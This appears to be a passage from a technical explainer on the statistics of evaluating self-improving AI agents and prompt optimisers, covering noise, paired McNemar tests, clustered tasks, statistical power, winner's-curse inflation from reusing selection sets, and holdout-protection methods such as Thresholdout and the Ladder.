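With 500 tasks of evenly spread difficulty, V(task) is 1/12 and V(attempt) is 1/6. If true performance also varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, one run with one attempt per task gives a standard error of 3.0 points. Making five attempts per task in that run lowers it to 2.5. Making one attempt per task in each of five separate runs lowers it to 1.8, but the team has to run the loop four more times.

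The cost of repeating a run varies widely. Ye and colleagues paid about $25 for one pass through WebArena, so six runs would cost about $150. A loop that retrains a large model in every round is far more expensive to repeat.

### Noise compared with claimed gains

Bjarnason and colleagues point out that papers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points from a single evaluation. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 2.1. An unchanged system tested twice would therefore appear to gain at least 2 points 17% of the time, and at least 3 points 8% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

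16 × σ²/δ²

evaluations, where σ is the standard deviation of a single score. With σ = 1.5 points, that means nine evaluations of each version to detect a 2-point gain and 36 to detect a 1-point gain. A 5-point gain needs only two.

Leaderboards often rank systems by smaller margins. In a snapshot of Terminal-Bench 2.0 from the data company Snorkel AI, the top ten entries ranged from 77.3% to 84.7%, and adjacent entries were at most 2 points apart. Each score had a 95% interval of 2 to 3 points either way. Those intervals probably cover only the variation between attempts. An interval that also allowed for the choice of tasks would extend at least 3.3 points either way for the top entry, assuming five attempts per task, which is the minimum *DeltaSelect* (2026) gives for version 2.1 of the benchmark. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points unless both systems ran on matching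 infrastructure.

The two memory methods originally showed larger gains on WebArena, 3.6 points for Agent Workflow Memory and 7.2 for ReasoningBank, each from a single run. Sampling noise probably does not explain those gains. Its standard deviation on all 812 tasks is only about 1 point, judging by how often Ye and colleagues' agent without memory succeeded in some runs of a task and failed in others. The weaker models of the time may have had more to learn from notes, and the usual task order may have helped.

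Even when a loop's total gain is far larger than the noise, noise can determine whether many of the individual changes are accepted. For example, if a loop gains 30 points through 15 accepted changes, each adds only 2 points on average, which may be within the noise.

### An untrained model that seems to learn

General figures for noise don't always apply to the statistic a study reports. A direct check is to run an unchanged system, called a frozen control, through the same evaluation as the changed ones. Any improvement it shows must be noise. Xu and colleagues built their study around such a control and found that several common measures showed progress in a model that had not trained.

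One measure counts the problems a model gains and loses during training, changes that average accuracy can hide. Researchers often compare one answer per problem before training with one afterwards. This comparison made the frozen model appear to lose 9 problems and gain 6, out of 200 from the maths benchmark MATH-500. After real training, the same result would have looked like evidence that the method did more harm than good. Yet the model solved one of the "lost" problems in 89.8% of attempts both times. When Xu and colleagues estimated success rates from 128 attempts per problem and counted only clear moves from one side of 50% to the other, the frozen model lost one problem and gained none.

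Another measure, the expansion rate, is supposed to show whether training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do. It takes the problems that the original model never solved in 128 attempts and gives the fraction that the trained model solves at least once. On 60 problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the original model failed 25 in all 128 attempts. In a second set of 128 attempts, the same model solved seven of those 25, an expansion rate of 0.280 with no training.

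This happens because a model can fail 128 times in a row on a problem it is able to solve. If its true success rate is 0.5% per attempt, it has a 53% chance of failing all 128 attempts and then a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128. Selecting the problems a model failed therefore includes some on which it was merely unlucky, which is the winner's curse in reverse.

### Why one control measurement is not enough

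Xu and colleagues found that requiring two successes instead of one does not reliably prevent false expansions. It does bring the rate to zero in the frozen model's comparison, where all seven false expansions were single successes. But each of their training experiments had begun by testing the untrained model, so they had 11 independent evaluations of it, which they compared in 110 ordered pairs. With a threshold of two, the false expansion rate averaged 0.058 and reached 0.136 in the worst pair. One self-trained model had scored 0.048, which looked like a small real effect beside a control of zero but was slightly below the average rate with no training.

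A statistic's null, its value when nothing has changed, has sampling error. If each of 25 problems independently has a 5.8% chance of a false expansion, a single comparison will show none 22% of the time. The threshold of two successes looked right because Xu and colleagues had chosen it to remove the false expansions in the one comparison they examined. The null came close to zero only with a threshold of five, and the right threshold would differ for another benchmark or number of attempts.

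With only four evaluations of the untrained model, the estimated null could range from 0.022 to 0.098, depending on which four were used. It took nine evaluations to keep the estimate within 0.02 of the value from all 11. Calculating the null from theory gave 0.044, which was too low. The control must also match the experiment's design. On a larger set of problems, a control tested twice lost 5 problems, but one tested four times, as often as the trained models, typically lost 8.

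Xu and colleagues also tested whether self-training made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, running the test three times on the same saved models. The refusal rate after majority-vote training appeared to change by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and only the second result was statistically significant. A study that had only that result could have reported a safety problem.

Instead of using a threshold, they pool all 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gives 1,408 attempts at each problem, and compare the trained model's 128 attempts with this baseline. For each problem, Fisher's exact test gives the probability of at least as many successes as the trained model had if the success rate had not risen. If the untrained model never succeeded in 1,408 attempts, two successes in 128 have a probability of about 0.7%. A further correction keeps the expected share of false positives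 among the detected improvements below 5%. As a check, they treated each of the 11 evaluations in turn as if it came from a trained model, and the test detected no improvements. With only 11 evaluations, however, this check can't rule out a false alarm in up to about a quarter of evaluations.

### What training changed after allowing for noise

Xu and colleagues used this test to compare self-training with distillation, in which the model learns from a stronger model's solutions. All methods used the same training problems and a similar number of examples. On AIME, distillation raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points across three seeds, while majority-vote self-training changed it by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points.

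The difference was clearest on 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Distillation improved results on 8 to 11 of these problems with each seed, while the self-training methods improved results on zero to two. In a regression, distillation helped with these problems more than its larger overall gain would predict. But on the 10 problems that the untrained model never solved, the difference was not statistically significant. The results therefore support the claim that distillation helps more than self-training with rarely solved problems, but they leave open whether either method creates new abilities. They also come from one small model and three rounds of light training.

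Self-training had real effects elsewhere. Of 1,163 problems that the model had solved about half the time, it gained 149 and lost 106 after training on its own solutions with correct final answers. A matched frozen control typically gained 10 and lost 8. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but that average alone would not have shown the losses.

A frozen control cannot catch errors that appear only when the model changes. On the same 1,163 problems, distillation seemed to do the most damage, with 177 losses. The trained model had copied its teacher's long-winded style, and the share of answers cut off by the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after the first round. Among the answers it finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%. Some of that rise may have occurred because the problems it finished were easier, but the length limit caused at least part of the apparent damage. The frozen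 model kept its old style, so its results did not show this effect.

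## Why test the old and new versions on the same tasks?

If one version of an agent scores 50% and the next scores 56%, the new version may be better, or its tasks may have been easier. Testing both versions on the same tasks rules out the second explanation. It can also make the comparison much more precise if researchers compare the results task by task.

Take the coding agent from the first section, whose incumbent solves 100 of 200 tasks. Suppose a new candidate solves 112, a gain of 6 points, and the results line up as follows:

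| | Candidate solves | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent solves** | 92 | 8 |
| **Incumbent fails** | 20 | 80 |

The candidate wins 20 tasks that the incumbent failed and loses 8 that it solved, so there are 28 discordant tasks.

### The variance of a difference

Let a be the incumbent's result on a random task and b the candidate's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The measured gain is the average of b − a over n tasks, and its variance is

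[Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)] / n

The covariance is positive when the two versions tend to pass and fail the same tasks. If each version had its own random sample of 200 tasks, the covariance would be zero and the standard error would be

√((0.50 × 0.50 + 0.56 × 0.44) / 200) = 0.050

or 5.0 points. The 6-point gain is only 1.2 times that, and two equally good versions would differ by at least as much 23% of the time.

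On shared tasks, b − a equals +1 for a task won, −1 for a task lost and 0 for the rest. If q is the fraction of discordant tasks (those won or lost) and Δ is the gain, the variance of b − a is q − Δ². Here the variance is 0.14 − 0.06² = 0.136, and the standard error of the gain is √(0.136/200) = 0.026, or 2.6 points. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 11 points, instead of −4 to 16. Separate samples would need about 730 tasks per version to give the same precision.

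Miller recommends the paired analysis wherever practical because it needs no extra evaluations. Pairing helps more when the versions are more alike. If the two versions in the example passed tasks independently of each other, they would disagree on half the tasks, and pairing would not reduce the variance. Wang compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), which is the variance of one model's score and about half the unpaired variance. Successive versions in a self-improvement loop are often more alike than the models in those pairs. For Hu and Tang's rewritten instructions, the variance per task was roughly 0.03 to 0.2.

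### Why only the discordant tasks show which version is better

With one attempt per task, the 172 tasks on which the versions agree provide no evidence about which is better. Each version's pass rate is the share of tasks that both solve plus the share that only it solves. The share that both solve cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other, so the candidate is better exactly when it is more likely than the incumbent to solve a discordant task (one that only one version solves).

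If the versions are equally good, each discordant task is like the toss of a fair coin. The statistician Quinn McNemar based a test on this idea in 1947. In the exact form of the test, the p-value is the probability that 28 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 8. Here p ≈ 0.036, so the gain is significant at the usual 5% level, although the unpaired test did not find a significant difference.

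A normal approximation would give p ≈ 0.02, which is too optimistic because the sample that matters here is 28 tasks, not 200.

The same 6-point gain is less convincing when the versions disagree on more tasks. If the new version wins 50 tasks and loses 38, p rises to about 0.24, whereas with 12 wins and no losses it falls to 0.0005. Tasks on which the versions agree still affect the size of the gain, since 12 net wins are a gain of 6 points on 200 tasks but only 3 points on 400.

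*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used McNemar's test to check whether more efficient ways of running a model made it less accurate. Running one model's attention calculations at lower precision cut its accuracy by 0.79 percentage points on 25,282 questions. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, so the evidence of a real drop was very strong (p ≈ 0.00002). The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 0.44 points, which would have left the result in doubt.

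The number of discordant questions was not enough to detect the damage. The damaged version disagreed with the original on 9.0% of questions, but another compressed version disagreed on 8.7% and was as accurate as the original. Even rerunning the original model changed 1.3% of the results.

Because only disagreements count, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions that are unlikely to produce any. They removed 5,604 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because the original model got each of them right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten. The remaining questions included 86 to 89% of the disagreements. This saves money when the aim is to detect damage, but it is riskier in a self-improvement loop, because a new ability would show up on tasks that the old version always fails.

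### Ignoring the pairing and breaking it

Some analysts test both versions on the same tasks and then apply the unpaired formula. Their estimate of the gain is still correct, but the formula ignores the pairing. Kübler and colleagues calculate that this makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large for two models that score about 50% and disagree on 10% of questions. A loop that used this formula would reject many real improvements, and a developer using it to check for harm would miss real damage.

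Comparing scores from different tasks, dates or settings is a worse mistake. Differences in task difficulty no longer cancel out, so no analysis can recover the precision of a paired test, and the comparison may also be biased. Two random samples of tasks cause no bias, but subsets are often not random. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) simulated tests of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by picking software repositories at random and then picking tasks within them. The average score was 3 to 4 points below the full-benchmark score. If a developer tested the old version on samples like these and the new version on the full benchmark, an unchanged agent would appear to improve by 3 to 4 points on average.

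A model's score can depend heavily on the test settings. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, in the same harness. Another model, Devstral-2, solved 63.5% in one harness and 34.9% in another.

Even when the tasks are the same, a slow server can skew the comparison if a loop stores the incumbent's results and compares every later candidate with them. The developer can reduce this risk by interleaving the runs, testing both versions on one task, in random order, before moving on to the next. This requires a fresh run of the incumbent, but if four candidates share that run, it adds only a quarter to the number of evaluations.

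### Published baselines

Researchers often compare a new agent with a published score because rerunning the old agent would be expensive or impossible. Miller's formula for this case needs only the two scores and their standard errors:

SE(difference) = √(SE(old)² + SE(new)²)

It works even if the two evaluations used different random samples of tasks. In the example it gives 5.0 points again, so the new agent would need a lead of about 10 points to be significantly better.

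If both evaluations used the same 200 tasks, the true standard error is probably smaller, but it can't be calculated from the two totals alone. With scores of 100 and 112, the number of tasks that only one version solved could be anywhere from 12 to 188, so the standard error could be anywhere from 1.7 to 6.8 points. Wang's rule of thumb suggests about 3.5 points for a typical pair of models, which would make a 6-point lead inconclusive.

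If an old agent's result on each task has been published, anyone can run a paired test against it without rerunning it. SWE-bench's maintainers keep these results for many of the agents on their leaderboard, and Qiu found them for 135 submissions. The two evaluations may still differ in their hardware, time limits or number of attempts, so a significant result doesn't necessarily mean that the agents themselves differ.

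### Several attempts at each task

Several attempts at each task average out some of the luck in an agent's output. If both versions make m attempts at each of n tasks, and their outputs are equally variable, Miller's formula for the variance of the gain becomes

[V(effect) + 2 × V(attempt)/m] / n

V(effect) measures how much the true effect of the change varies from task to task, and V(attempt) is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task.

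With one attempt per task, we can't separate the two parts. Suppose repeated tests show that V(effect) contributes 0.036 of the 0.136 in the example, and the two versions' attempts contribute 0.05 each. Five attempts per task would lower the standard error from 2.6 points to 1.7, and unlimited attempts would lower it to 1.3. One attempt on each of 1,000 tasks would lower it to 1.2 with the same total number of attempts as the five-attempt design, so it is better to add new tasks if they are available.

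Repeated attempts help a paired comparison more than they help a single score, because pairing has already removed the difficulty that the versions share. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two models that each solve about half:

| Analysis | Difference needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 11 |
| Unpaired, many attempts | 8 |
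| Paired, one attempt | 8 |
| Paired, many attempts | 2 to 4 |

The analysis should average each version's attempts at each task, subtract the old average from the new, and treat the n differences as the data. Treating five attempts at 200 tasks as 1,000 independent pairs would give a standard error of 1.2 points in the example instead of the correct 1.7. McNemar's test no longer applies because it needs pass/fail results, and a task's score can now rise from two successes in five to four in five. For such scores, Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test, which randomly swaps the labels "old" and "new" on each task, recalculates the gain, and repeats this many times to see how often chance produces a gain as large as the real one.

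A system's average success rate can rise without the system becoming able to do anything new. Wang gives the example of one model that has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another that has a 90% chance. If each model answers every question many times and submits its most common answer, both score close to 100%. Users could therefore get the same improvement from the first model by asking it each question repeatedly.

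### Sharing the random numbers

Developers can also give both versions the same random numbers for choosing tokens, as Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) do in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. The two versions then make the same choice whenever their probabilities are the same. Two identical copies of a model would never disagree, whereas with separate random numbers they would produce discordant tasks by chance. Sharing the random numbers doesn't change the expected difference between the models. On three benchmarks of general knowledge, school maths and programming, this method needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions.

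The method requires control over how the models sample their tokens, and the models must share a vocabulary. It works best when the models are similar, as they are in many self-improvement loops. But agents work through long tasks, where small differences accumulate. Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated runs of an unchanged agent at temperature 0, which removes randomness from sampling, and half of the pairs had diverged by about the 56th token. Shared random numbers can't keep two agents' outputs aligned for long if even an unchanged agent's runs diverge this early, so the saving for agents is probably much smaller.

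### Tasks that come in groups

McNemar's test and the paired formula assume that tasks are independent. If tasks come in groups of g, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of about

1 + (g − 1) × ρ

Suppose the 200 tasks come from 40 repositories with five tasks each, and the differences between the versions have a correlation of 0.1 within a repository. The variance of the average difference then rises by 40%, which raises its standard error from 2.6 to 3.1 points and leaves the 6-point gain just short of significance. Miller's paired and clustered formula makes this adjustment from the data by adding up the deviations within each repository before squaring the totals.

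Qiu tested how well the simple factor predicts real results. GSM-Symbolic makes many variants of each school maths problem from a template, and a model that solves one variant usually solves the others (ρ ≈ 0.74). Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The simple factor predicted a 2.8-fold increase, but the true increase was about 3.5-fold. The prediction was too low mainly because the factor ignores the limited supply of templates.

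Coding tasks from the same repository were much less alike, with a ρ of about 0.04. The standard deviation of scores on 40 tasks was 7.1 points when the tasks were chosen at random and 9.0 when 20 came from each of two repositories. These figures are for single scores. The correlation may be lower for differences between versions, because much of it came from some repositories being harder than others, and pairing cancels shared difficulty. A change that helps with only one repository would raise the correlation.

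When the tasks come from very few groups, no formula can recover the missing information. Qiu calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole repositories, and they contained the true score only 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Ordinary intervals, widened using a correlation estimated from earlier agents' results, contained it 94 to 95% of the time.

Rewordings of one question need similar care, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

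### How many tasks are enough?

The power of a test is its chance of giving a significant result when there is a real gain. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of independent tasks needed to detect a true gain of δ is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ² ≈ 7.85 × v/δ²

where v is the variance of the difference on one task. A v of 0.1 is in the middle of Hu and Tang's range:

| True gain (points) | Paired, v = 0.1 | Paired, v = 0.2 | Separate tasks, v = 0.5 |
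|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 160 | 390 per version |
| 5 | 310 | 630 | 1,570 per version |
| 2 | 1,960 | 3,920 | 9,810 per version |
| 1 | 7,850 | 15,700 | 39,200 per version |

Miller's example gives 969 as the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference. Because of an arithmetic slip, it uses a variance of 1/9 when its assumptions imply 1/12, so the correct number is 727.

Many agent benchmarks are too small to reliably detect the gains developers hope to find. With v = 0.1, the smallest gain that can be reliably detected is about 4 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and about 9 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Even in the 200-task example, a true gain of 6 points would be statistically significant only about 60% of the time.

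Bjarnason and colleagues' estimate that nine evaluations of each version are enough to detect a 2-point gain applies to performance on a fixed list of 500 tasks. For a claim about coding tasks in general, repeating the list does not reduce V(effect). If V(effect) is 0.036, as in the example, even unlimited attempts at 500 tasks can reliably detect only gains of about 2.4 points or more.

A loop's total gain is much easier to confirm than the gain from each change. The loop in the previous section gained 30 points through 15 changes. Confirming a typical change would take about 2,000 tasks, but a few dozen fresh tasks could confirm the total gain. So a developer may have good evidence that the final version is better but almost none about which changes improved it.

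### Choosing the winner still causes bias

Pairing makes each comparison less noisy, which shrinks the winner's curse but does not remove it. McNemar's test assumes that someone chose the candidate before seeing the results. But suppose the candidate in the example was the best of 16, none of which had any effect. Each had a 1.8% chance of doing at least as well as 20 wins to 8 losses. The chance that at least one of the 16 would do so is 25% if their results are independent, and somewhat lower if the same random variation in the incumbent's results affects every comparison.

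Analysts can correct for testing several candidates at once. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered methods to any number of models and adds such a correction. But the correction requires a fixed list of candidates, which a self-improvement loop does not have. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a paired test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but its guarantee also covers only one candidate at a time. Hu and Tang point out that these tests lose their guarantees if analysts choose the best of several candidates or reuse the tasks in later rounds. After the first commit, part of the incumbent's score may come from luck on the same tasks used to judge the next candidate.

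## What happens when the same tasks decide every round?

Most self-improvement loops use the same selection set in every round, and the proposer writes its next candidates in response to earlier results on those tasks. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse. It lets luck build up from round to round and invalidates the usual corrections for testing many versions.

### How inflation builds up

Suppose the starting agent scores 50% on 200 tasks, which is also its true pass rate. In round 1, the loop commits a candidate that scores 54% but has a true pass rate of 51%, so the incumbent's score is now inflated by 3 points. In round 5, it commits another that scores 57% but has a true pass rate of 52%. The log records a gain of 3 points for the round 5 change, but the true gain is 1 point, and the inflation rises from 3 points to 5. The amount by which a commit's gain is overstated always equals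 the change in the incumbent's inflation, so the overstatements add up over the run.

Hu and Tang measured this in greedy loops that ran for 20 rounds with up to four candidates per round. The table shows the incumbent's average inflation in points, relative to the starting version's:

| Tasks in the selection set | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
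| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Inflation rose quickly at first and then more slowly. More rounds made it worse, but the number of tasks mattered much more.

### Why corrections for a fixed list no longer work

If someone fixes k versions before seeing any scores, it is easy to allow for having tested them all. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for n tasks:

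P(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n)

With 80 versions and 200 tasks, we can be 95% confident that every score is within 14 points of the truth.

In a loop, the list of candidates depends on the scores. Even if the proposer is told only whether each candidate was accepted, there are two possible versions of the second candidate, four of the third, and 2⁷⁹ of the 80th. The bound has to cover all of these, including those the loop never wrote, because luck on the selection set helped determine which ones it wrote. With about 2⁸⁰ possible versions instead of 80, the margin grows from 14 points to 38. If the proposer receives exact scores or failed tasks, there could be many more possible versions.

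The actual bias can grow too, as Blum and Hardt show in what they call a boosting attack. On a test of 200 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, an attacker can submit 80 sheets of random answers, keep those that score at least 50%, and answer each question by a majority vote of the kept sheets. Each kept sheet agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The vote scores about 64% on average, while the best single sheet scores nearly 59%. With 1,000 sheets, the vote scores about 89% and the best single sheet less than 62%. On new questions, all of them would score 50%.

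An honest analyst can make a similar mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 variables unrelated to the label being predicted. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in both a training set and a holdout of 10,000 examples, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The standard error was half a percentage point, so an ordinary confidence interval would have excluded the true accuracy. The holdout score was biased because the analyst had also used the holdout to choose the variables.

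### A lucky incumbent is hard to replace

Reuse can also make a loop more likely to reject real improvements. Suppose the incumbent's true pass rate is 50% but it scores 55% on the selection set. If a candidate with a true rate of 53% has an error that is independent of the incumbent's, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, it will beat 55% only about 18% of the time. If the incumbent had scored its true 50%, the candidate would beat it about 91% of the time.

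Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It blocks bad changes as well as good ones. A candidate that is 3 points worse than the incumbent would pass 9% of the time if the incumbent's score were accurate, and almost never if the score were inflated by luck. Lock-in should also be weaker for small edits, since the edited system behaves much like the incumbent and so keeps much of its luck.

Some of Hu and Tang's measurements fit this account. With 16 tasks, commits against an incumbent that had itself won on those tasks overstated the gain by an average of 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 points in their model for fresh tasks. In loops with 256 tasks, the share of candidates that outscored the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that did better on held-out tasks fell only to 16%. The loops may therefore have been rejecting real improvements,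 but many of these improvements may be noise, because most were smaller than the held-out test's standard error of 1.8 points. The share of candidates that improved by more than 1.8 points on held-out tasks fell from 32% to 2.3%, almost as steeply as the share that outscored the incumbent.

Drawing new tasks every round would prevent lock-in, but in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, the loops did worse than those that reused the same tasks. Over three runs with 64 tasks per round, the fresh-task loops made 33 commits, compared with 16, and their average real gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3. When most proposals are harmful, each fresh draw is another chance for one to be accepted by luck. However, the fresh-task loops also had fewer valid candidates per round, and there were only three runs. Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause, so neither the size of lock-in nor its net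 effect is known.

### Reported and real gains

Hu and Tang's early experiments had a flaw. The proposer saw failures from the selection set, so a larger set also gave it more varied examples to learn from. For their main study, they took the failures from a separate pool, wrote down their hypotheses before the runs began, and ran each loop eight times with new seeds. They used four combinations of model and task, with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The table compares the smallest and largest selection sets, in points:

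| Model and task | Real gain, 16 tasks | Real gain, 256 tasks | Inflation, 16 tasks | Inflation, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 tasks and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The drop in this gap was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance in the fourth, Banking77 (p = 0.058).

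More tasks produced a better final version on some jobs but not clearly on others. On TREC, the larger task set increased the smaller model's real gain by 10.5 points and the larger model's by 6.4. On GSM8K, the difference of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance. Better measurement helps only if the proposer writes some good candidates, and these proposers rarely did on Banking77 and GSM8K.

In the early experiments, loops with 16 tasks seemed to lower the model's accuracy on Banking77 by an average of 5.4 points over three runs, but the decline was not statistically significant and did not replicate. In the new study, four of eight runs lost accuracy, and the average change was −0.6 points. The score on the selection set rose by 12.5 points, so the model usually appeared to be improving steadily when it was not.

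The inflation persisted with a stronger proposer. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions for the 1.5-billion-parameter one, real gains on TREC rose to between 26 and 33 points, but inflation with 16 tasks was still 14 to 22 points across the three jobs.

These loops all started from a one-sentence instruction, which is easy to improve. A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, made essentially all of its gain in the first round. Hu and Tang therefore restarted it from a competent instruction produced by one of its earlier runs. After that, only 5% of its rewrites on TREC improved on the incumbent.

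They also tested two widely used prompt optimisers. GEPA asks a language model to reflect on failures and rewrite the instruction, then returns the version with the best score on a validation set, which serves as its selection set. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions at the start and searches among them. Both used Qwen3.5-4B for the tasks and a model with 27 billion parameters to write the instructions. The table gives average gains in points:

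| Method and task | Reported, 16 tasks | Real, 16 tasks | Reported, 256 tasks | Real, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop from a competent start, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop from a competent start, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA from a strong start, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
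| GEPA from a strong start, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 tasks, the reported gain was too high in every row. Similar reported gains could also correspond to very different real gains. GEPA's reported 18.8 points on Banking77 corresponded to a real gain of 1.2, while its 15.9 points on TREC with 256 tasks slightly understated the real gain. GEPA's developers report accuracy on separate test sets, so these figures do not cast doubt on its published gains. Each optimiser row has only five runs, and Hu and Tang added four of the eight loop runs after seeing the results of the other four.

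Whether a small selection set hurts the final prompt depends on the optimiser. MIPROv2 chose from almost the same instructions with either set, and the larger set roughly doubled its real gain on TREC but took 16 times as much evaluation. GEPA had a fixed budget of evaluations, so a smaller set let it try more versions. When Hu and Tang extended the comparison to 2,250 evaluations, GEPA collected 91 versions with 16 tasks and nine with 256. Its real gains on TREC were almost equal, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. A developer who only wants a good prompt might reasonably choose the small set and the longer search, but would need other tasks to measure how good the prompt is.

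GEPA's results also suggest how much reusing tasks adds to the ordinary winner's curse. For those 91 versions, the formula for the best of several candidates predicted an overstatement of 14.1 points, but the actual overstatement was 26.5. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. The formula assumes that the candidates have not already been selected for luck, but GEPA builds new versions from ones that scored well on the same tasks.

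### Limiting what the proposer learns

Reuse can be made safer by revealing less about the selection set, or holdout. Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, lets the analyst query the holdout only through a program. The analyst can use a separate training set freely. To check a model, the program compares the model's accuracy on the two sets. If the accuracies differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus random noise, the program returns the training accuracy, and the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. Otherwise it returns the holdout accuracy with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

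Until Thresholdout's budget runs out, every answer is close to the truth with high probability, however the analyst chooses the questions. The number of questions can even grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them use any of the budget. In the experiment with 10,000 useless variables, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. But by the proof's constants, answering 80 questions to within 5 points with 95% confidence and a budget of five would take a holdout of about 27 million tasks. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for practical use, and their experiment used weaker settings that the proof does not cover.

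Their other method, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout and limits how many times the answer can be yes. In a loop, the question could be whether a candidate beats the incumbent by some margin. With 80 questions and at most seven yes answers, there are about 3.5 billion possible histories, far fewer than the 2⁸⁰ possible without the limit. The chance of a false yes is at most 3.5 billion times what it would be for a question fixed in advance, so each test still has to be extremely strict.

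Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It compares each submission's score with the best so far. If the new score is better by a set margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the old best score, and the participant learns nothing about how close the submission came. A margin of 5 points allows only about 20 improvements between 0 and 100%, which limits the number of possible sequences of displayed scores.

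The Ladder guarantees that the displayed score stays close to the true score of the best submission so far. After k submissions, its error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On a leaderboard that shows every score, a boosting attack can produce an error on the order of √(k/n). In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's error stayed small while the ordinary leaderboard's grew rapidly. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, the Ladder gave almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

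The Ladder can't make a small test precise, though. Blum and Hardt's formula requires more than 30,000 tasks to guarantee an error below 10 points after 80 submissions. They also prove that, with k submissions and n tasks, no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k/n), even if the submissions are fixed in advance. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The same would probably apply to a loop with many parallel proposers that each have their own incumbent and share what they learn.

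### Why large public benchmarks have survived reuse

For years, researchers suspected that the problem described by the theory had occurred on the most heavily used benchmarks. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

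The pattern across models suggests that a decade of overfitting did not cause this drop. If researchers had been tuning their models to the old images, newer models should have lost more accuracy than older ones, but they lost less. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell by 12.5 points on ImageNet, and the best model fell by 10.7. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they almost exactly recovered the old ImageNet accuracies by using only the easiest images.

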